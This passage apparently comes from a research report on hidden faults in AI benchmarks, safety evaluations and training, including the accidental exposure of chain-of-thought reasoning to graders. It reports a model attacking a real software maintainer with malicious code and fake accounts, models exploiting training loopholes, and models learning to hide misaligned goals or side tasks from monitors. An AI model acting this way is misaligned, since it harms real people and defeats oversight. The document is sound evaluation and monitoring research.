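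Anthropic found a fault of this kind when it ran the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own servers. Its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the discrepancy to how the servers enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processor limits. A server can reserve memory for a task and kill the task if it exceeds a limit. Anthropic had set both the reservation and the limit to the recommended value, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's servers let tasks exceed their allocation temporarily.

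Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strictly enforced ones.

Crashes explain only part of that gap. Between the strict setting and three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score rose by only about 2 points, which could be chance (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the resources and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The avoided crashes could account for at most 1.6 points of that rise, so the rest must have come from approaches that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of Python libraries, which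 exhausts the memory under tight limits, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little.

Tight resource limits therefore favor efficient programs, while loose ones favor models that make good use of large resources. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 problems. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match. Bjarnason and colleagues also measured variation between identical runs, which adds to this uncertainty.

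Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, released in May 2026, fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight of them had too few resources for at least one valid approach, and nine relied on outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release. Others had instructions that contradicted their tests, such as a task that specified a PostgreSQL query but tested for a Spark SQL one. Most tested agents scored higher on the new version. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1%, so the corrections also changed the gaps between agents.

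Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method for the whole benchmark. The maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the best models rarely reach. Sonnet 5 was an exception. It used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. The maintainers had not turned on a setting for longer outputs that might have helped it. They also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because solutions were public.

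Scores from before and after such changes are not comparable, so developers can now tell from the version number what they have to redo. If the first digit changes, they have to run the agents again. If the second changes, they only have to regrade the old outputs. If only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the problems in an audit had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. This figure is often quoted and easy to misread, because the audit covered only 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. The audit found 82 flawed problems, which is 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, but tests that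 reject correct programs should be much rarer among problems that o3 solved reliably.

At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems. In 49 of them, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not mention. One problem asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The tests for one mathematics library problem cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one. Seven more problems had other flaws.

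The flawed tests didn't put a firm limit on scores, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9% at the time, so that limit might have seemed to explain why progress on the benchmark was stalling. In one of the tasks GPT-5.2 solved, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't specify. The model's chain of thought referred to a later version of the software that had introduced the parameter. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. On such tasks, the flawed tests partly measure whether the answer was in a model's training data.

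OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro but later withdrew that advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher audited the 731 public tasks and judged 200 (27.4%) to be broken, while engineers counted 249 (34.1%) in a separate review.

Some of these faults can raise scores. One model had already reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, which the engineers found to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The leaked fixes in the repositories could explain other passes. A team can't correct a published score by adding back the broken tasks, because it doesn't know which of them the model passed.

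### Baselines measured too low

An error in a baseline's score can make a model appear to have improved when it hasn't. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025) argued that some reported gains from reinforcement learning came from underestimating the original model's score.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of mathematics problems, but 15% of its answers are in a format the grader can't parse. Its measured score is 51%. After reinforcement learning, it can solve 61% and always uses the expected format, because only answers the grader could parse earned a reward. The researchers report a gain of 10 points, of which 9 come from formatting.

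Here the harness mismeasures a good model, unlike in the case that Limozin and colleagues repaired, where it correctly measured a badly trained baseline. Readers can spot this error more easily because the original model usually has published scores elsewhere. Learning the format does not support a claim that the model has become better at reasoning, though it is arguably a real improvement, since users need readable answers too.

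### A safety test that deleted the question

Safety tests run on the same kind of software. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran five widely used tests on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5). TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs measure social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmless requests.

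They varied four settings of the harness:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Four wordings, one of which asks for step-by-step reasoning |
| Sampling | Temperature 0, 0.3 or 0.7 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0, 3 or 5 |
| Scoring | Find the answer in the model's text, or compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers |

Some combinations are impossible, because comparing probabilities involves no sampling and so has no temperature setting, and CrowS-Pairs can be scored only by comparing probabilities. Scoring the text therefore gives 3 models × 4 tests × 4 prompts × 3 temperatures × 3 numbers of examples = 432 results, and comparing probabilities gives 3 models × 5 tests × 4 prompts × 3 numbers of examples = 180. Each of these 612 results is one model's score on one test in one configuration.

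After an earlier version of the experiment, a code review found eight bugs. The worst one affected long prompts. The harness limited prompts to 2,048 tokens and cut any excess from the end, where the question comes after three or five worked examples. The models therefore received examples without the question, and their answers were still scored. The corrected harness cuts from the beginning, so it may lose the first examples but keeps the question. The average run then took about 430 seconds instead of 180, because the models were processing prompts of the intended length. The short running time had been a clue to the bug, but only for someone who knew how long the test should take.

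Another bug was in the parser, which looked for words such as "yes" or "unsafe" only in the first 64 to 96 characters of the model's text, so it could miss the verdict of a model that explained its reasoning first. Li and colleagues estimate that this affected at most 3% of answers to the prompts concerned. The harness also used an AI classifier's labels for ToxiGen examples that had no human label. In CrowS-Pairs, the harness reversed the direction of the stereotype in 84% of the items, but this did not change the main score, which measures only the size of the bias.

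Li and colleagues had kept the old results, so they could compare all 612 scores before and after the fixes:

| Group of results | Average change (points) | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | −1.2 | 40.3 |
| 3 examples | +1.5 | 48.9 |
| 5 examples | +1.6 | 50.6 |
| Mistral | −1.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen | −0.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi | +3.5 | 50.6 |

One score changed by half the scale, but the average over all 612 results rose by only 0.6 points, so anyone who checked only the average would have concluded that the bugs were harmless. Prompts without examples are short, so the truncation bug probably doesn't explain the 40.3-point change in that group, and another of the eight fixes must have had a large effect too.

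The bugs also affected the models unequally. Yi gained 3.5 points from the fixes and the other two lost a little, so the old harness had put Yi at a disadvantage of about 4 points on average. In the corrected BBQ results, Qwen's average lead over Yi is only 1.3 points, so a 4-point disadvantage could easily change which model looks less biased. However, the before-and-after comparison covers only scores, so it doesn't show how many rankings the bugs reversed.

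### Three models in any order

Fixing the bugs did not make the rankings stable. For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the configurations in which each one scored higher. If A beats B in 30 of 48 configurations and B beats A in 18, the minority share is 18/48, or 37.5%. This table gives the largest minority share for any pair of models, and the number of different rankings of all three, out of six possible:

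| Test | Configurations | Largest minority share | Rankings that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could put the three models in any order by choosing the settings. On TruthfulQA, the results for one pair of models were almost evenly split. One model led in 23 configurations, and in the rest it trailed or tied.

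Some of these reversals occur because the two scoring methods measure different things. A model can assign the highest probability to the right answer and still generate something else. When Li and colleagues compared only the configurations that score by probability, the ranking on TruthfulQA was always the same. But among those that score the generated text, the largest minority share was still 36.1%. The sixth ranking on XSTest also depended on including a temperature of 0.7, which is not standard for these tests.

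The number format mattered less. The main experiment used 4-bit weights, and switching to BF16 in 54 of the configurations changed the score by a median of 1.7 points. The ranking was the same in 17 of 18 comparisons, though one of Yi's XSTest scores fell by 20.7 points.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the best current models. In a smaller test with four configurations, larger versions of Qwen and Yi were much less sensitive to the settings on XSTest, ToxiGen and CrowS-Pairs. Qwen's range on XSTest shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8. But its range on TruthfulQA grew from 49.4 points to 63.1, so larger models aren't reliably less sensitive.

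Even a full list of settings may not be enough to reproduce a score. Li and colleagues ran Qwen on TruthfulQA in three popular evaluation packages with nominally identical settings, and it scored 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%. For example, one package compares the probabilities of complete answers, while another compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. The packages may also have selected different questions.

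### Bugs and choices

The truncation bug and the scoring method both changed scores by dozens of points, but they need different remedies. Deleting the question is clearly a mistake, so a developer who finds the truncation bug can fix it and discard the old scores. Multiple-choice and open questions are both reasonable ways to test bias, and neither gives the one true score. The evaluator therefore has to report which was used and, if the conclusion is important, check whether it holds with a different method.

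*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured the effect of two such choices. One was the scaffold, a program that organizes a model's work, for example by giving it tools or splitting a task into parts. The main study scored 60,112 answers from six leading models on tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds.

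Two of the scaffolds made little difference on average. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for equivalence. The third, map-reduce, splits a task among several calls to the model (workers) and merges their answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points.

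The split usually removed the answer options from a multiple-choice question. A worker then answered an open-ended question, and the final step had to match the worker's answer to the options. In a check of 150 questions, half contained option markers before the split, but at most five still did at any one worker position. Removing the options is arguably halfway between a bug and a design choice. Real systems lose information when they split a task, but their users rarely send them multiple-choice questions. A lower score caused by missing options is therefore weak evidence that such a system treats its users less safely.

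A follow-up experiment varied the answer format, using five models. Removing the options raised the score by 4.8 points on the bias test and 19.6 on the sycophancy test. It lowered the score by 9.2 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test included for comparison. Gringras also tried a scaffold that gives every worker the full question, and the number of acceptable answers out of 1,100 hardly changed:

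| Format | Direct | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 772 | 772 |
| Open question | 843 | 837 |

The format effect may come partly from the grader. A program extracts the chosen option from a multiple-choice answer, but an AI judge has to assess an open one. Gringras found that grading with a simple keyword detector would have created, reversed or exaggerated the result in four of five exploratory findings about refusals.

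The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds have little effect on average, but that average can't replace a test of the particular model and scaffold a company plans to use. The comparisons between models also call for some caution, because Opus 4.6 helped write the evaluation software.

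The original sycophancy questions in Gringras's study tested factual knowledge about AI instead of sycophancy, a mistake no software check would have found. Gringras noticed this after registering the plan, added a real sycophancy test, and kept the old questions as a control.

### Refusals counted as failures

A low pass rate on dangerous tasks may mean that the model can't do them or that it never tried. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts, the complete records of nine models' attempts at its private hacking challenges. Each model tried each of the 71 tasks ten times. AISI did not name the models, which came from two developers, A and B.

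Model B4 had the most serious problem. About 30% of its transcripts were unusually long, around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. It usually entered these refusals into the answer-submission tool, so the harness returned a message that the answer was incorrect and let the model continue. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

The pass rate counted all these attempts as failures. If a model refuses to try 30% of the tasks and solves half of the others, its score is 35%, even though it may be able to solve 50%. Someone who gets around the refusals would then have a more capable hacking tool than the evaluation measured.

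Three other models, B1 to B3, called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. They often declared a task impossible or asked the user for help, and the harness kept telling them to continue. AISI had also set all the reasoning models to a high reasoning effort, but the two from developer A hardly used their reasoning mode. Reporting only the settings would have misled readers about what AISI had tested.

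The pass rate for B4, at least, did not measure hacking ability. The analysis does not show how much higher the scores should have been, because AISI did not rerun the attempts with these problems fixed, and some of the models might have failed anyway.

### Did the model think its victims were simulated?

Researchers can be wrong to suspect that a result is an artifact, and they can sometimes test the suspicion. In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, and the models also had access to the real internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 by its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software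 project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas" and said they were part of the simulation. If this belief caused the attack, the incident would largely be an artifact of a test that mixed a simulated network with the real internet, and poor evidence of how the model treats people it knows to be real.

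AISI tested this explanation by replaying the incident (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Agents that work for a long time periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI simulating the results of its actions so that it could not harm anyone. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would hurt a real person.

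With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. If the belief that the maintainer was simulated had caused the attack, the attacks should have become rarer as the model's answers changed.

The result counts strongly against the idea that Mythos 5 merely lacked information. What the model believed while working is less clear, because a direct question may prompt it to consider something it would otherwise ignore. Across the models that attacked in the replays, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons to think otherwise. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI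 coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the model was motivated by completing the task.

An explicit prohibition worked much better than information alone. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 31%. Developers usually put such rules in the original instructions, not in a summary, so this experiment doesn't show how well an ordinary rule would work.

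The replay could have produced its own artifact, since this time the internet really was simulated, and a model that noticed might attack because it knew nobody would get hurt. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replays for this reason. Six of the seven models they included often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked but more often suspected an alignment test.

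That suspicion makes it hard to interpret a larger evaluation with 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 0% for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models considered this much more often. The newer models may be safer or may be better at recognizing the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

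The harness also limited another result. Opus 4.8 delivered malicious code in 8% of runs, but it often reached the maximum length of text it could process before a run ended. Its rate could have been higher with longer runs.

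## Reasoning that was graded by accident

Researchers usually learn that a model suspects it is being tested by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. This also helped OpenAI catch models that were exploiting their training environments. But a chain of thought is better evidence about a model if training never rewarded how the reasoning looked.

Developers therefore try to reward only a model's actions and outputs, not its reasoning. If the reward is the same whether or not the model writes "I'll fake this result", training doesn't push the model to leave the sentence out. Once a grader penalizes such sentences, their absence is weaker evidence that the model is behaving well. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and a set of tests would lead 90% of such models to mention it in their reasoning. If a model completes the tests without mentioning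 one, the chance that it has a hidden goal falls from 10% to 1.1%. If training has made these models less likely to mention the goal, so that only 50% would do so, the chance falls only to 5.3%.

Reasoning text can be incomplete even when it was never graded. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic expresses little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text is complete and accurate, because studies have found that many models leave out unflattering information. It makes the weaker claim that thinking that takes many steps has to appear in the text. If so, a model could leave out a simple motive but would struggle to work out a complicated plan without writing about it.

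### A grader that works as designed

The transcript of an attempt contains the model's reasoning, actions and answer. To keep the reasoning out of the reward, code has to remove it before the grader receives the transcript. If the code for one environment skips this step, nothing raises an error. The grader reads a longer text and returns a valid score, which may even be more accurate because the reasoning helps it recognize cheating.

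Suppose a model makes four attempts at a spreadsheet task and invents a missing sales figure every time. In two of the attempts, it writes in its reasoning that the figure is made up. A grader that sees only the spreadsheets scores all four attempts 0.8, so every score equals the average and every attempt has zero weight in the update. A grader that also sees the reasoning scores the two attempts with an admission 0.2 and the other two 0.8, for an average of 0.5. The training code then lowers the probability of the first two with weight 0.3 and raises the probability of the other two with the same weight. Because the model invented the figure in all four attempts, the update can only teach it to leave out the admission.

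If another group of attempts included some honest ones, the same grader would rightly score those higher. A grader that sees the reasoning can therefore improve a model's behavior while hiding the misbehavior that remains.

### What happened at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to reward code in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task) used to train Claude Mythos Preview. The error occurred in graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, for which the report does not give separate shares. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which is mainly about a similar case at OpenAI, gives 8% for all three models.

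Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, had already described a smaller error, which let the reward depend on the reasoning in less than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The share was tiny, but a model's reasoning about a harmful request is the kind a grader might reward or punish.

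The larger fault made a statement in Anthropic's February risk report wrong. Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that directly encouraged their reasoning to look any particular way. This was part of its argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its testers. The April report repeats the statement with "generally" added, then describes the error. The correction weakens the February argument but does not overturn it, because the argument also relied on other evidence, such as the model's unreliability at complex tasks.

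The disclosure may also help explain an earlier result. In a test called SHADE-Arena, researchers tell a model to complete a harmful side task while appearing to work only on an ordinary one. With reasoning turned on, Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. Anthropic suggested that the newer models' ability to avoid mentioning the side task might come from training on older models' reasoning, or from their occasional habit of writing reasoning-like text in their answers. Accidental grading is a third possible cause, especially since Anthropic (2025) said it did not train on Opus 4.5's chain of thought. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show which cause mattered.

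Another Anthropic experiment tested whether Opus 4.6 hid information in the exact wording of its reasoning. Researchers fine-tuned two copies of its base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, one with the original reasoning and the other with a paraphrase. The two copies scored about the same on AIME 2025, so the original wording apparently contained no useful hidden code. But this test would not detect a model that leaves a subject out of its reasoning, because doing so requires no code.

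Anthropic (2025) acknowledged in a pilot risk report that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. This case was different because it involved no technical error. The company had no strict policy against such pressure then, but it had moved away from it by the time it trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic discovered the extent of this pressure only because METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked about it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the model had received no negative reward for reasoning about deception, reward hacking or other misaligned behavior. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details,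 Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Anthropic attributed the confusion to internal miscommunication.

METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. But it objected to concluding that a model has no misaligned goals because none appear in its reasoning, since the model could learn in training not to state them.

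### Whether the graders had a reason to care

After the April disclosure, one reader objected that the error probably had no effect, because a model that fills in a form or solves a physics problem is judged on whether the result is right. A program that compares the final file with the correct one gives the same reward whatever the reasoning contains, so training puts no pressure on the reasoning.

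That argument is sound for such programs, but according to Anthropic, the graders that received the reasoning sometimes included preference models. A preference model scores a response by predicting how people would judge it, and its score can depend on anything in the text it receives. The reply to the objection was that developers often include general standards of conduct in a grader's instructions. Even a grader that judges only whether the task was completed could give a lower score to a model that announces a plan to cheat.

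Graders also had reason to object to behavior in computer-use tasks, where Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was sometimes overeager and took risky actions without permission. A model that considers such an action in its reasoning could get a lower score than one that takes it without comment.

The 8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of episodes in which this error put pressure on the reasoning. The true share depends on how many of those episodes used a grader that could react to the reasoning, and Anthropic has not published that number. Anthropic says the error would have applied "some supervision" to the chain of thought, and it doesn't know whether Mythos Preview's reasoning changed significantly.

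### OpenAI's investigation

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed similar accidents. It had scanned its past training runs with an automated system it built to detect training on the chain of thought, and found that AI graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety group that reviewed the investigation, these models include GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training transcripts.

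OpenAI first tested whether seeing the chain of thought changed the graders' scores. It compared a grader that could see the chain of thought with one that could not. As a baseline, it compared two graders that could not see it and whose instructions were worded slightly differently. The graders agreed about as often in both comparisons, so access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the reward.

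Next, OpenAI checked whether the models had become harder to monitor. Its monitorability score, g-mean², multiplies the share of misbehavior that a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehavior and clears 95% of harmless cases scores about 0.86, and one that flags everything scores zero. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

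A steady score during one run is limited evidence, because other changes in training could have offset a drop caused by the exposed reasoning. OpenAI therefore repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also ran experiments to test how much chain-of-thought grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. The grading did not change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples to this grading than the training of any affected model OpenAI had released.

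Redwood Research had received an early draft of OpenAI's report and asked for missing information. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood's reviewer concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the accident would otherwise have added about deploying the models. This is a personal judgment, and it depends on trusting OpenAI. The reviewer wrote that the case would be "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure readers.

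### Why a small effect could escape both tests

The remaining concern is mostly about rare statements. Redwood imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected transcripts, and that the grader lowered the reward only for those. The model might then learn to stop mentioning the goals while still having them.

The comparison of graders would probably miss this. Suppose two graders without access to the reasoning disagree on 3% of transcripts because of their wording, and access raises that rate to 3.1%. A researcher would need about 460,000 transcripts for each comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

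The two kinds of disagreement also have different effects on training. Write the reward as

$$r = s - \delta c,$$

where $s$ is the score for the visible work, $c$ is 1 if the reasoning contains a statement the grader dislikes and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is the penalty. As with the probability gaps between engines, random errors in $s$ largely cancel out, so their total grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, while the penalty's total grows with the number itself. If the average push from the penalty is a thousandth the size of the random error in one episode, the accumulated error is about 32 times larger than the accumulated penalty after 1,000 episodes. The two are equal after a million episodes, and after 100 million the penalty's total is ten times larger.

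The monitorability score could miss the change too. It measures whether a monitor can recognize certain behaviors in a set of test tasks. The score will stay the same if the model reasons as openly as before about those tasks, even if it no longer mentions its goals elsewhere.

Redwood's estimate of the pressure contains an arithmetic error. It multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gets 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the correct product is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.0015% of all transcripts. The printed figure would be right for 1% of the affected transcripts, the share the reviewer uses in a footnote. That footnote guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, of which 1.5 billion would be affected. Using 0.1% instead gives 150 million tokens, equivalent to 15,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each.

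The correction weakens one of Redwood's arguments. The reviewer wrote that reinforcement learning at OpenAI may be so extensive that even 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of it exceeds the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. The corrected fraction is a tenth as large, so it is less likely to exceed the training in that research. OpenAI does not publish the scale of its training, so outsiders can't check the comparison with either figure.

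The simple one-parameter model of how shortcuts spread gives another reason to doubt the scenario. In that model, training has little effect on a behavior with a probability of 0.1%, and even less on rarer ones. A penalty would therefore reduce such statements more easily than eliminate them. But a real model has many parameters and could learn something broader, such as never discussing its own motives. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

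OpenAI's experiments with deliberate grading don't rule out the scenario either. Redwood finds them compelling for the properties they measured, but a model's tendency to sound confident may respond to training at a very different speed from its tendency to mention a misaligned goal. Redwood suggests repeating the experiments with properties closer to mentioning a misaligned goal.

Redwood puts the chance that the accident suppressed signs of misalignment at about 3%. If it did, the reviewer expects a monitor would probably still detect a model planning a harmful action, because the model's reasoning about the action would remain visible. But researchers would lose evidence of the model's motives before it acts.

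That distinction depends on models being unable to hide the reasoning they need. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and called this limitation reassuring. More recently, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as one of the best models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. As models get better at this, monitors can rely less on harmful plans showing up in the text.

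### Pressure without a grader

A model's reasoning can be dishonest even if graders never see its chain of thought. Developers often begin a model's training with transcripts from an earlier model, so it can inherit habits that training rewarded in the earlier one. Anthropic traces such habits to older models that had some incentive to minimize harmful content in their reasoning. Training on answers can also affect reasoning, because a model that learns to sound innocent in its answers may learn to do the same in its reasoning.

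Redwood Research considers it very plausible that either of these effects matters more than OpenAI's accident. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* makes a similar point about the Claude models. One contributor guesses that Anthropic's models reveal much less of their thinking than OpenAI's, largely because of how Anthropic trains them and not mainly because of the accidents. In this view, the models don't clearly separate reasoning from answers, so pressure on the answers also affects the reasoning.

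A preliminary experiment at UK AISI suggests another cause. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained open models in a programming environment with known loopholes and told them not to use the loopholes. The models learned to use them anyway. In a run with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, the model's reasoning didn't match its actions, but in a run without the penalty it did. The comparison covers only two runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

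These other causes make it harder to measure the harm from accidental grading. A model whose reasoning became less open after such an accident might have done so without it.

### Reading a sample of grader inputs

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have found the larger fault by reading 100 random examples of exactly what its graders received. If a fault affects a share $f$ of the inputs, the probability that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one affected input is $1-(1-f)^n$. For the faults at the two companies, this gives:

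| Share of inputs affected | 100 inputs read | 1,000 inputs read | 30,000 inputs read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the smaller Opus 4.6 fault) | 1% | 9.5% | 95% |

The calculation assumes that the person reading the inputs recognizes the problem. Redwood points out that a reader who doesn't know that graders should never see the reasoning could notice it in the input and not realize anything was wrong. The reader also needs the exact input the grader received, since a transcript saved elsewhere may differ.

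Random sampling is inefficient for rare faults, but a developer often knows where to look. If an environment always sends its grader the same parts of a transcript, reading one grader input from each environment will find the fault, even if that environment rarely appears in training. If a fault depends on the stage of training, the developer can sample each stage separately. If all the affected episodes in the 0.01% case came from the last tenth of training, they would make up 0.1% of that tenth, and a random sample of 100 inputs from it would have a 9.5% chance of including at least one.

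Redwood estimates, in what it labels as speculation, that noticing the larger fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that one person could have built a process to catch such environments fairly reliably before training in a couple of weeks. The sample has to come from the environments a developer is about to use, and these may not be ready until shortly before the run.

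### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood also proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to read the inputs. A program changes only the reasoning in a finished transcript and grades both versions. If the grader can't see the reasoning, the change can't affect the reward. Kim and colleagues' test for attention leaks uses the same logic, changing only the last token.

If a grader always gives identical inputs the same score, a single score difference after changing only the reasoning proves that the grader received it. An AI grader may score the same transcript differently each time, so the program must also grade unchanged transcripts twice to measure the normal variation. Suppose repeated scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and its average over 1,000 transcripts has a standard error of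 about 0.02, so an average drop of 0.1 points would be clearly visible.

If the program only rephrases harmless reasoning, a grader that reads every word may still give the same score. Inserting an admission of cheating is more likely to change the score. To detect access that doesn't affect the score, a developer can insert a unique string into the reasoning and search the grader's input for it.

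This method could also test Redwood's scenario directly. OpenAI compared graders by their overall agreement, which would barely change if a grader reacted to only one transcript in a thousand. If researchers inserted a statement about power-seeking goals into the reasoning of every test transcript, any such reaction would affect every score. A few hundred transcripts could then be enough to show whether the affected grader lowered scores for such statements. If it did not, that would rule out this scenario for that grader. If it did, researchers would still need to retrain the model without the exposure and compare how often the two versions mention such goals.

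## How often findings may rest on such faults

All the faults described so far came to light because someone noticed an odd result or went looking for one, so they can't show how common such faults are. No study appears to have measured how often safety or alignment findings rest on a silent bug. The closest attempt, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations seriously. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified all ten alone. A study of at least 30 papers, with two people classifying each, is in progress. These results are evidence about how likely a bug is to be caught, but they don't show how common bugs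 are, because an unchecked claim may be correct.

### What audits of other research found

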